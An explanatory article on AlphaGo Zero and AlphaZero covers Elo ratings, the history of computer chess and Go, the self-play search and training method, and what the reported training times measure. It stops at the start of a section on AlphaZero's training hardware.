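# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: what self-play in board games shows about fast gains in AI capability

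## Computer chess and Go before 2017, and how playing strength is measured

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, made public in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Both programs began with only the rules and chose their first moves at random, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from human games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaZero passed the human level in chess and shogi within a day, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering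 Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

Some people see this as a warning. AI developers test their models at intervals, and a system that can go through the whole range of human skill in three days might look weak at one test and be far better than any human by the next. How strong the warning is depends partly on exactly what was fast in 2017, and compared with what.

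A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A Go network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, an estimate of who will win, or both. Training means adjusting the weights a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to some target. A training run is the continuous training of one network from its starting weights to its final ones. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during the run. An evaluation point is a moment when someone measures what the system can do. A run can produce hundreds of checkpoints but have very few evaluation points if engineers don't test most of the copies.

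In self-play, a program generates its own training data by playing against itself or its earlier versions. A program is superhuman at a task when its match results or rating put it above the best human players. The term applies only to that task, so AlphaGo was superhuman at Go even though it could not play chess.

Self-play was an old idea by 2017. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces it through TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote around 1990. TD-Gammon started from random weights and a bare description of the board, and by playing itself it reached the level of an intermediate human player. With a simple look-ahead added, it played at world-class level in 1992. Self-play was less successful in Go before 2017, where two programs that used it, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only weak amateur level.

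### The Elo scale

Nobody can open up a player, or a network, and count the skill inside. Strength in chess and Go therefore comes from results, and the usual scale is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. A lead of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. The 800-point underdog can expect one point from a hundred games.

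A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so 200 points are about 3.2 to 1, 400 points are 10 to 1 and 800 points are 100 to 1. Adding leads multiplies the odds, so two leads of 200 points, each worth about 3.2 to 1, combine into a lead of 400 points, worth 10 to 1. The scale has no natural zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. That study could set zero at perfect play because it used small boards of the game Hex, on which an existing program plays perfectly. Full-size Go has no such reference point, so a rating of 5,000 alone does not show how far a player is from perfect play.

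In practice, researchers work backwards from game results to ratings. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the first AlphaGo paper, ran a tournament among Go programs and fitted the ratings that best accounted for the results. They tied their scale to human ratings using one player, the European champion Fan Hui, who was already rated 2,908. The strongest version of AlphaGo was rated 3,140, which is 232 points higher. The formula gives an expected score of 79% for that lead, and AlphaGo had won eight of its ten games against him.

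Ten games are too few to measure a difference in strength precisely. A player with an expected score of 55%, a lead of about 35 rating points, would win eight or more out of ten about one time in ten. Matches between programs can run to hundreds of games, so the difference in strength between two programs is usually known much more precisely than the difference between a program and a person. On a chart of program strength, the level marked "human champion" is therefore less certain than the shape of the curve that crosses it.

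Very large rating gaps are hard to verify. The version of AlphaGo that played in January 2017 was rated 1,119 Elo points above the one that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so by the Elo formula the older version should win about one game in 630. Confirming that directly would take an enormous number of games. Gaps this large are instead estimated from games involving players of intermediate strength, and the estimates are reliable only if rating differences add up from one player to the next.

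A single list of Elo ratings cannot always predict the results between every pair of players. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no list of ratings can predict all three results. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that Elo ratings can still settle on definite values in such a pool, but that the values depend on who plays whom. Elo can also mispredict results when the order of strength is clear. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C almost always, Elo would combine the two 60% results into odds of 2.25 to 1 and predict that A beats C only 69% of the time. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that for some very simple games with a clear order of strength, the Elo score fails to recover that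 order properly. Their alternative predicted the outcomes of real games significantly better than Elo did.

These corrections are mostly minor for the history of Go and chess programs. If two programs have played many opponents and their ratings differ by 1,000 points, one is much stronger, whatever the exact figure. A larger limitation is that a rating averages results over the opponents in a pool and the games they happened to play, so it doesn't show how bad a player's worst game is. A program that plays superbly in every ordinary position but collapses in one strange kind of position keeps its high rating as long as no opponent steers the game there.

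### Chess: a steady climb

In 1951 Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game of chess, before any machine could comfortably run it. Forty-six years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It won through large-scale calculation, which Plaat puts at 200 million positions per second on 480 specially built chips. This was twice the speed of the version that had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 the year before.

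AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives the best year-by-year record of computer chess before and after that match. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, wanted to know how often technologies make sudden jumps. It measures these jumps, which it calls discontinuities, in years. If a record suddenly reaches the level that the old trend would have reached ten years later, that is a ten-year discontinuity. For chess, the group used the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware over thousands of games. It looked at the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no discontinuity of ten years or more.

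The largest irregularity was a four-year jump in 2008. The association switched some programs to much faster computers in the same year that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. The average program gained about 120 points, roughly what the faster hardware would add. Other rating lists that had not changed their computers also showed a big jump when Rybka arrived, so the leap came partly from better software and partly from the change in test conditions.

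AI Impacts takes 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, but its curve of playing strength shows no marked change that year. Deep Blue used special chips, so it was not included in a list for standard hardware. Ordinary programs improved steadily throughout this period and continued at about the same rate after passing the human champions. By 2006, Deep Fritz could compete with the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while running on a single ordinary processor and examining 8 million positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

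### Go: decades at amateur level

This approach failed in Go. Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo paper uses estimates of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. Both games are too large to search to the end. A chess program can stop after some moves and judge the position by rules that people wrote, and the value of the pieces is a good start. Go has only one kind of piece, and whether a group of stones is strong or already lost may depend on a fight on the other side of the board. Experts long thought it hopeless to write a formula for judging Go positions.

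*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates how long Go programs took to reach human beginner level and then superhuman level. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were playing better than human beginners, so reaching beginner level took less than 19 years. Going from beginner to superhuman took more than 30 years, ending in 2017. Grace acknowledges that the early evidence is thin. Go programs rarely entered human tournaments in those years and so had no ratings, and the estimates rely on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, and on a wiki kept by Go players.

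Grace also had to infer the end date. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but one short match does not prove that it was the stronger player. Grace reasoned from a later match, in which AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100 against the version she took to have played Ke Jie. If that version would have won more than 11% of its games against him, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half. This follows from the Elo model, in which odds multiply across players, so 89 to 11 times 11 to 89 gives even odds. The calculation assumes that differences in strength add up across three players, but the 11% threshold is so low that the conclusion depends little on this assumption. Using the Lee Sedol match of March 2016 instead would move the end date by about a year, which hardly matters on a scale of decades.

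Progress over those decades was uneven. Go programs built on the chess model stalled in the middle of the amateur range. Human players start at around 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu, and then count up through the amateur dan ranks; professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, let programs improve again. Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The Monte Carlo version judges a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, so it needs no formula for a good position. It spends more of its effort on the moves that have been doing well.

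In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old child with the help of an 11-stone head start. By about 2011 the program Zen had reached 5 dan amateur, better than the great majority of people who play Go as a hobby. By 2015 Zen and its rival Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan on KGS, a popular online Go server where one dan is worth about 230 Elo points. Plaat writes that the level of play before AlphaGo had been stagnant for years around the strong amateur mark, and that experts expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years away. It came sooner, but the programs that AlphaGo overtook were already good. Popular accounts that skip from 1997 to the Lee Sedol match leave out this progress.

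### AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo initially on human games. It used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go server by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, to train a network to predict the human's next move. The network predicted correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier work. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights to make winning moves more likely. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind also trained a separate network to estimate the winner from a given position, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The playing program combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search.

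AlphaGo used self-play from the beginning, but it built on training from human games. Within the full program, the network trained to imitate people worked better than the one trained further through self-play, even though the self-play network was stronger on its own. Silver and colleagues suggested this was probably because people consider a varied handful of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while the self-play network had narrowed its choice to the single move it rated best.

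In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, by 5 games to 0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they also played. In a tournament against other Go programs, a version of AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games. It was rated more than 900 Elo points above the program Crazy Stone, though people disagree about whether that was a break in the trend.

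AlphaGo became famous five months later, in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol 4 to 1 in Seoul. Lee had won 18 international titles and expected to win. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would have chosen. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers later checked the program and found it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. Lee won the fourth game, which showed that one of the best players in the world could still beat AlphaGo in a single game at that time.

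Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo, called AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by 3 games to 0 in Wuzhen, China.

| Version | Match | Result | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | 176 graphics chips, many machines | 3,144 |
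| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 48 of Google's AI chips, many machines | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Online series, winter 2016–17; Ke Jie, May 2017 | 60–0; 3–0 | 4 of Google's AI chips, one machine | 4,858 |

The ratings in the table come from a single tournament that Silver and colleagues held for the AlphaGo Zero paper, with five seconds per move. AlphaGo Fan's rating of 3,144 in that tournament is close to the 3,140 in the first AlphaGo paper. AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,714 points from Fan to Master in about fifteen months, and Master used far less hardware than Fan.

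All three versions used human games, according to DeepMind's own account (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), but the later ones relied more on self-play. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind trained the winner-predicting network on games that the complete program played against itself, and repeated the procedure several times. AlphaGo Master already had AlphaGo Zero's learning method and network design, but it started from human games and used some hand-written descriptions of the position. AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, learned without starting from human games.

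Human players have not caught up since. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, beat the open-source Go program KataGo by 2 games to 1, under conditions that heavily favored him. In the deciding game, he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Even so, hardly anyone had expected him to win the match. He won the second game by four and a half points after almost five hours, becoming the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo.

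### Three measures of speed

This history looks slow or fast depending on the clock, and arguments about AlphaGo Zero often go wrong by switching clocks halfway.

One way to measure the speed of progress is to count the hours from the start of a single training run to a given checkpoint. Well-known figures, such as the 36 hours AlphaGo Zero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee, use this measure. It is also the relevant measure for anyone who wants to catch a dangerous ability before it grows further, because the tests have to happen during the run.

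Research took 46 years in chess, from Turing's program to Deep Blue, and nearly 50 years in Go. During those years people invented everything AlphaGo Zero's training required, including tree search, neural networks that work on images, and chips fast enough to train them. Dean, who teaches this material at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to her students, but those pieces took decades to become standard. The three-day figure for AlphaGo Zero's training excludes that earlier work, as well as a preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the settings of its search.

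Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training, and the length of a training run is a poor guide to it. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's imitation network for about three weeks, ran the self-play stage for a day and trained the winner-predicting network for a week, always on 50 graphics chips. Those 29 days add up to 1,450 chip-days, or about four years of work for one chip, not counting the work of generating 30 million games for the last stage. With twice as many chips and the work divided perfectly, the same training would have taken half as long, but the amount of calculation and what the network learned would have been the same. A short run can therefore mean that a method learns efficiently, or merely that it used many chips.

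Two of these measures can both be correct and still give opposite impressions of the same program. AI Impacts' chess curve has one point per year. A training run that goes from random moves to world-champion strength in a day fits between two of those points, and the curve stays smooth if the finished program is only somewhat better than the previous year's best.

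## AlphaGo Zero: from random moves to beyond the champions in three days

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeating one cycle. The program played a game against itself, using a neural network and a tree search together to choose each move. Training then adjusted the network so that, without searching, it could match the search's moves more closely and predict the winner more accurately. The adjusted network made the next search stronger. DeepMind did two training runs from random weights, the first for three days and the second, with a larger network, for 40 days.

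### The network and the search

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19 like the board. Eight grids mark the current player's stones now and over the previous seven turns, eight mark the opponent's over the same period, and the last shows which color is to move. The history matters because Go forbids repeating an earlier position, and the current board doesn't show which positions have occurred.

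The network uses this input to compute p, a list of 362 move probabilities, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The list p has one probability for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. A v of 1 means a certain win, −1 a certain loss, and 0.2 a 60% chance of winning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks to compute p and v.

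The search improves on p by looking ahead. In self-play it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For every move a in a position s, the program stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of simulations N(s,a) that have gone through the move, and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions those simulations reached. One simulation goes like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
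2. The network evaluates that new position once and outputs its p and v.
3. The program carries v back up the path, adding 1 to each N and updating each Q. The sign flips at every step, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The term U is

U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum counts all simulations that have gone through position s, and c_puct is a constant. U is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so with enough simulations Q decides. AlphaGo Zero dropped the fast, partly random games of older Go programs and relied on v alone to judge a new position.

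This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. A position has three legal moves, the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and c_puct is 1. The table lists each move's Q + U before each simulation, followed by the value the simulation returned, from the perspective of the player to move.

| Simulation | A | B | C | Move followed | Value returned |
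|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, highest P) | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.22 | A | −0.4 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.24 | B | +0.3 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | B | +0.3 |

Before simulation 3, for instance, B has a Q of 0.4 and a U of 0.3 × √2 / 2, or 0.21, for a total of 0.61. By simulation 6, the search has gone so long without trying A that A's U outweighs B's higher Q. The program tries A again, gets an even worse value, and returns to B.

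After eight simulations, A has two visits, B has six and C has none. The search converts these counts into probabilities π, with π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts, so π is 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C. As τ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. The network alone gave A twice the probability of B, but after this short search B has three times the probability of A. C would get its first visit within about twenty simulations if the values of A and B stayed the same.

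### Training on the search's results

For every position in a self-play game, the program saves the position, the search probabilities π and the eventual result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds these up and reverses the sign, so it is smallest when p equals π. The last term is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

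In the invented example, suppose that v was 0.1 and the player to move won. The first term is then 0.9², or 0.81. The second is 1.03, but would be 0.56 if p matched π exactly. To lower the loss, training raises v and the probability of B, and lowers the other two probabilities. Each step changes the weights only slightly and is computed from 2,048 positions at once.

Silver and colleagues describe the method as a form of policy iteration, a technique from 1960 that alternates between evaluating the current way of playing and improving it. In AlphaGo Zero, the search helps with both steps. It improves on the network's choice of each move, and because the program plays the improved moves, the game results measure the strength of the network and search together.

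### Why the loop feeds on itself

At the start, p is close to arbitrary and v is meaningless, so neither gives the search useful guidance. The only real information comes from the end of the game, when the rules determine who won. Positions a few moves from the end are the easiest to learn to evaluate, since little can still change. Once v is roughly right for those positions, a search from slightly earlier ones can reach them and return useful values, which become the next training targets. Accuracy can spread backwards through the game this way without anyone supplying a good move.

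Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level. A program that trains against a fixed weak opponent soon wins every game and can then learn nothing more from the results. AlphaGo Zero always faced a player as strong as itself, whether at hour 1 or hour 70. It improved quickly because it repeated the training cycle many times; Silver and Hassabis stress that each turn of the cycle improved the program by only a small amount.

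Self-play loops like this often fail. A program can learn a trick that beats its latest version, then learn to counter that trick, and keep cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors while forgetting what it knew before. Earlier research had led people to expect such cycling and forgetting, but Silver and colleagues observed neither. The most likely reason is the search. When the opponent plays a position badly, its own search tends to find a better reply before the network can learn to steer toward that position, so the trick stops working. Another group, which had developed nearly the same method independently, found that training stayed stable even after it removed several other features that might have explained the stability, including the large pool of older games and the random noise in move choice.

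For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, the program drew its move at random from π, and afterwards it played the most visited move. At the root of every search, it also mixed random noise into P with a weight of one quarter so that the search might try any legal move, though it could still reject bad ones.

### Three days of training

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero trained for 700,000 steps and played 4.9 million games against itself without human intervention. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, to the surprise of DeepMind, which had trained AlphaGo Lee over several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind had the two programs play each other under the conditions of the Seoul match against Lee Sedol, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, running on four of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

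A score of 100–0 sets a minimum for the difference in strength but no maximum. A player with a lead of about 600 Elo points wins 97% of games and would win 100 in a row only about one time in twenty, so the real lead was probably larger. *DeepMind and AlphaGo*, a blog post on the history of the program, puts the rating after three days at about 4,500. This secondhand figure is consistent with the score, since it would make the lead about 760 points, and a player with that lead would win all 100 games between a quarter and a third of the time.

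AlphaGo Zero learned in only three days, but it needed a very large number of games to do so. In his lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates that the run contained about eight years of thinking time, compressed into three days by playing roughly a thousand games in parallel. His estimate implies about 130 moves per game. At 200 moves per game, the total would be twelve years. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many.

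The table lists several landmarks of the run that Silver and colleagues report in words, alongside their descriptions of sample games. The hours count from the start of training.

| Hours | Playing strength | What the games looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | Random moves |
| 3 | | Goes greedily for captures, much like a human beginner |
| 10 | | Favors a weak corner move |
| 19 | | Shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
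| By 24 | Beats a player trained on human games | |
| 36 | Overtakes AlphaGo Lee (rated 3,739) | |
| 47 | | Plays a corner invasion common among professionals more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | | Balanced, with several battles and a complicated fight, ending in a half-point win |
| 72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0; rated about 4,500 | |

In Go, "life and death" refers to whether a group of stones can avoid capture, and "influence" refers to how stones that don't yet surround anything will help in later fights.

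AlphaGo Zero's playing strength rose smoothly during training, but it did not learn individual skills in the order a person would. One example is the ladder, a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a few stones and the other extends them by one step, forming a zigzag that may cross the whole board. Whether the chase succeeds depends on what the zigzag runs into. People learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, when it already had a sophisticated grasp of much of the rest of the game. This may be because a person can learn a ladder as a rule (follow the zigzag and see what it hits), while the program had to search dozens of moves ahead or learn the pattern in its weights. The first AlphaGo avoided the problem because its programmers included the results of ladder searches in its input.

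A test that used ladders to separate beginners from experts would therefore have badly underrated the program. Counting the standard corner sequences in its games would also have been misleading. AlphaGo Zero discovered several that professionals use, played them often for a while, and then moved on to previously unknown variations, so the count would sometimes have fallen as the program got stronger.

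### A test every six minutes

The training system saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, which made about 700 in three days, or one every six minutes. It tested each checkpoint in 400 games against the best player so far, with 1,600 simulations per move and no randomness in the choice of move. If the checkpoint won more than 55% of the games, it became the new best player and began generating the self-play games. Otherwise, the previous best player kept generating them. Training continued from the newest weights in either case.

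The 55% threshold guards against luck. Two equally strong players would each win about 200 of 400 games, give or take ten, so a new checkpoint that was no better than the current best player would win more than 220 only about one time in fifty. If the rating rose from 3,739 at hour 36 to about 4,500 at hour 72, it gained about 21 points an hour, or two points per checkpoint. A new checkpoint was therefore rarely much better than the one before it, and it took about an hour and a half of training to gain the 35 points that made a new checkpoint a 55% favorite over the current best player.

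Few AI systems have been measured this closely. Testing every checkpoint in full would have taken 280,000 games, less than 6% of the number played for training. No person had to judge the results, because the rules of Go determine the winner. Developers test today's general-purpose models on far looser schedules.

The test measured only whether the new player beat the old one. It could not show when the program passed the best humans, or reveal a weakness that both players shared. To place the program on a wider scale, DeepMind ran further games against other programs with known ratings. Ratings from games among AlphaGo versions alone came out unrealistically high, because a program that learns by beating its own earlier versions becomes especially good at beating them. DeepMind therefore included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the final ratings.

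### Forty days with a larger network

DeepMind then started again from random weights with a network twice as deep and trained it for about 40 days, over 29 million games and 3.1 million training steps. The finished program had a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, and beat Master by 89 games to 11 in a match with two hours per player. The tournament ratings predict 87 wins out of 100, close to the match result. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about the program and its successor, puts the rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

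Progress slowed as training went on. The first run took a day and a half to get from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level, and the second took about three weeks to reach Master's. On a Go forum, one reader of the graph that Silver and Hassabis published noticed that the curve began to flatten at about AlphaGo Lee's strength and that progress was slow after day 15. He also saw two fairly sharp jumps, near days 33 and 36. This is one person's reading of an animated graph, and nobody has explained the jumps. A planned change in training does not seem to account for them, because DeepMind's last scheduled reduction in the size of the weight adjustments came after 600,000 steps, on about the eighth day.

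DeepMind stopped the run at 40 days because it wanted the people and machines for other projects. The run had not reached any known limit. But after 13 times the training time, and with a network twice as deep, the program was rated only about 700 points higher than the three-day program, far less than extrapolating from the first 36 hours would have suggested.

### What human games and network design contributed

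AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in several ways, so the 100–0 result does not show how much of the improvement came from learning without human games. DeepMind ran two experiments to separate the causes.

The first experiment used a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained to predict human moves in the KGS games that the original AlphaGo had learned from. This player was better at the beginning because it had experts to copy, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% correct compared with 49.0% for the three-day self-play network.

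The self-play network was better, however, at predicting the winners of professional games. Its average squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, on a scale from 0 to 1. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the figures in its table are clear.) AlphaGo Zero had apparently learned to play differently from humans, yet it judged positions from human games better than a network trained on them. A test that scored Go programs by how often they agreed with professionals' moves would have ranked the weaker network higher.

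The other experiment compared network designs. DeepMind trained four designs on the same two million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Two used the plain layers of AlphaGo Lee. The other two used residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added back to their output. Residual blocks came from image recognition and make very deep networks easier to train. Within each pair, one design had separate networks for moves and results, and the other had a single combined network.

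Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results. Silver and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to saved computation, and more of it to the network having to find a description of the board that serves both purposes.

These gains are as large as the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and the three-day AlphaGo Zero. They cannot simply be added to the gains from self-play, because all four networks learned from games that a strong self-play program had already produced. But a good share of the improvement that observers credited to learning from scratch must have come from better network design. AlphaGo Master, which shared the design but started from human games, supports this. It ended 327 points below the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and more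 than 1,100 points above AlphaGo Lee. Giving up human games evidently did no harm in the long run and may have helped, but it was not the main source of the program's strength.

### The same network with and without search

In the final tournament, DeepMind also entered the raw network of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which played the move it gave the highest probability, without search. It had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the same network with five seconds of search per move. At the speed of the self-play games, five seconds is enough for about 20,000 simulations.

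The 2,130-point gap between the raw network and the network with search is larger than the gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, it means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against itself with search. The raw network was about 150 points stronger than Fan Hui and several hundred points weaker than the best players in the world, but with search it was far stronger than all of them.

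A rating of 3,055 was still high for a network without look-ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) compares it with the raw network of the first AlphaGo, at about 2,200, and that of QZero, a newer self-play program, which settled at an estimated 2,000 to 2,100. Adding full search raised the first AlphaGo's rating by about 900 points, less than half of AlphaGo Zero's gain. Search probably helped AlphaGo Zero more partly because it could rely on much better estimates of who was winning.

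The same checkpoint played at the level of a strong professional when the raw network chose moves alone, and at a superhuman level when it ran with search. Both results are correct, so a claim about a network's capability needs to include how much computation it gets for each decision. A sudden rise in a program's results may come from a change in that amount, without further training.

### What the three days leave out

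The three days do not include the time spent developing the method. DeepMind's first attempts to learn from self-play alone had been unstable, and the team tried many variants before it found one that worked. AlphaGo Lee had used an early version of the idea, training repeatedly on its own games. The general approach was not obvious either. Plaat recalls that games researchers had long considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that many students' theses had confirmed this.

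No one intervened during training, but some of the program's settings came from earlier runs. DeepMind tuned the constants of the search, such as c_puct, with an automatic procedure that looked for the best self-play results, using a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, it tuned them again with the network from the three-day run. DeepMind submitted the paper in April 2017, so the method existed before AlphaGo played Ke Jie in May and half a year before the public heard of it.

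Nor did AlphaGo Zero start with a completely blank slate. Silver and colleagues list what it had from the beginning:

- **The rules, exactly.** The program knew every legal move and could compute the position that followed from it. It used this inside the search, thousands of times per move, as well as in the games themselves. A game ended when both players passed or after 722 moves.
- **A scoring rule that always works.** Human scoring assumes that the players have settled the borders of their territory, which random players never do. Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that gives a definite result for any final position. Tournament games used ordinary Chinese rules.
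- **The shape of the board.** The input was a 19 by 19 image, and the layers of the network suited a grid.
- **Symmetry.** A Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board, which gives eight versions of each position. The program used them in training and in the search. It also described every position from the side of the player to move, so that it didn't have to learn the game separately for Black and White.

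The list contains no advice on how to play well. All earlier Go programs had a standard rule against filling in the spaces that keep their own groups alive. AlphaGo Zero lacked even that rule and had to learn from losing games that filling them in is a mistake. But the first two items helped it a lot, because with an exact simulator and an automatic referee, the program could try out any move with very little computation and always get the correct result. Silver and colleagues present the list as what would have to be replaced for the program to learn a different game. For chess and shogi, exact rules and a clear result were easy to supply.

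## AlphaZero: one method learns chess, shogi and Go in hours

AlphaZero uses the same cycle of self-play, search and training as AlphaGo Zero, and the same loss function, but drops the features that suited only Go. Silver and colleagues described it in a December 2017 preprint, less than two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* in *Science* a year later, with new matches and, for Go, very different training times.

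### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, because its games of Go always ended in a win or a loss. Chess and shogi games can also end in a draw, so AlphaZero estimated the expected result, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1.

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board in both training and search. This does not work in chess, because pawns move only forward. AlphaZero does not use symmetry in any of the three games, including Go.

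DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search specifically for Go and ran 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaZero ran 800 and used the same settings for every game. The preprint lists one exception, the amount of random noise in the search, which DeepMind scaled to the typical number of legal moves. The *Science* paper adds another, the schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training.

AlphaZero also dropped the 55% test that a checkpoint had to pass before it could generate self-play games. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always played with the latest version. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a setup in which self-play switched to new weights every 1,000 training steps, which would be every 46 seconds at the pace of the 2017 chess run. DeepMind still measured the program's strength with a tournament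 between checkpoints, but training no longer depended on the results. The method stayed stable without the test, and Silver and colleagues got similar performance from every independent run.

### Hours, chips and games

The opponents were Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind used ratings from games played at one second per move to determine when AlphaZero overtook each of them. During training, 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) generated the self-play games, and a few dozen newer chips adjusted the weights. In the table, chip-hours are the hours AlphaZero took to overtake the opponent multiplied by 5,000, and the years of human play assume ten games a day.

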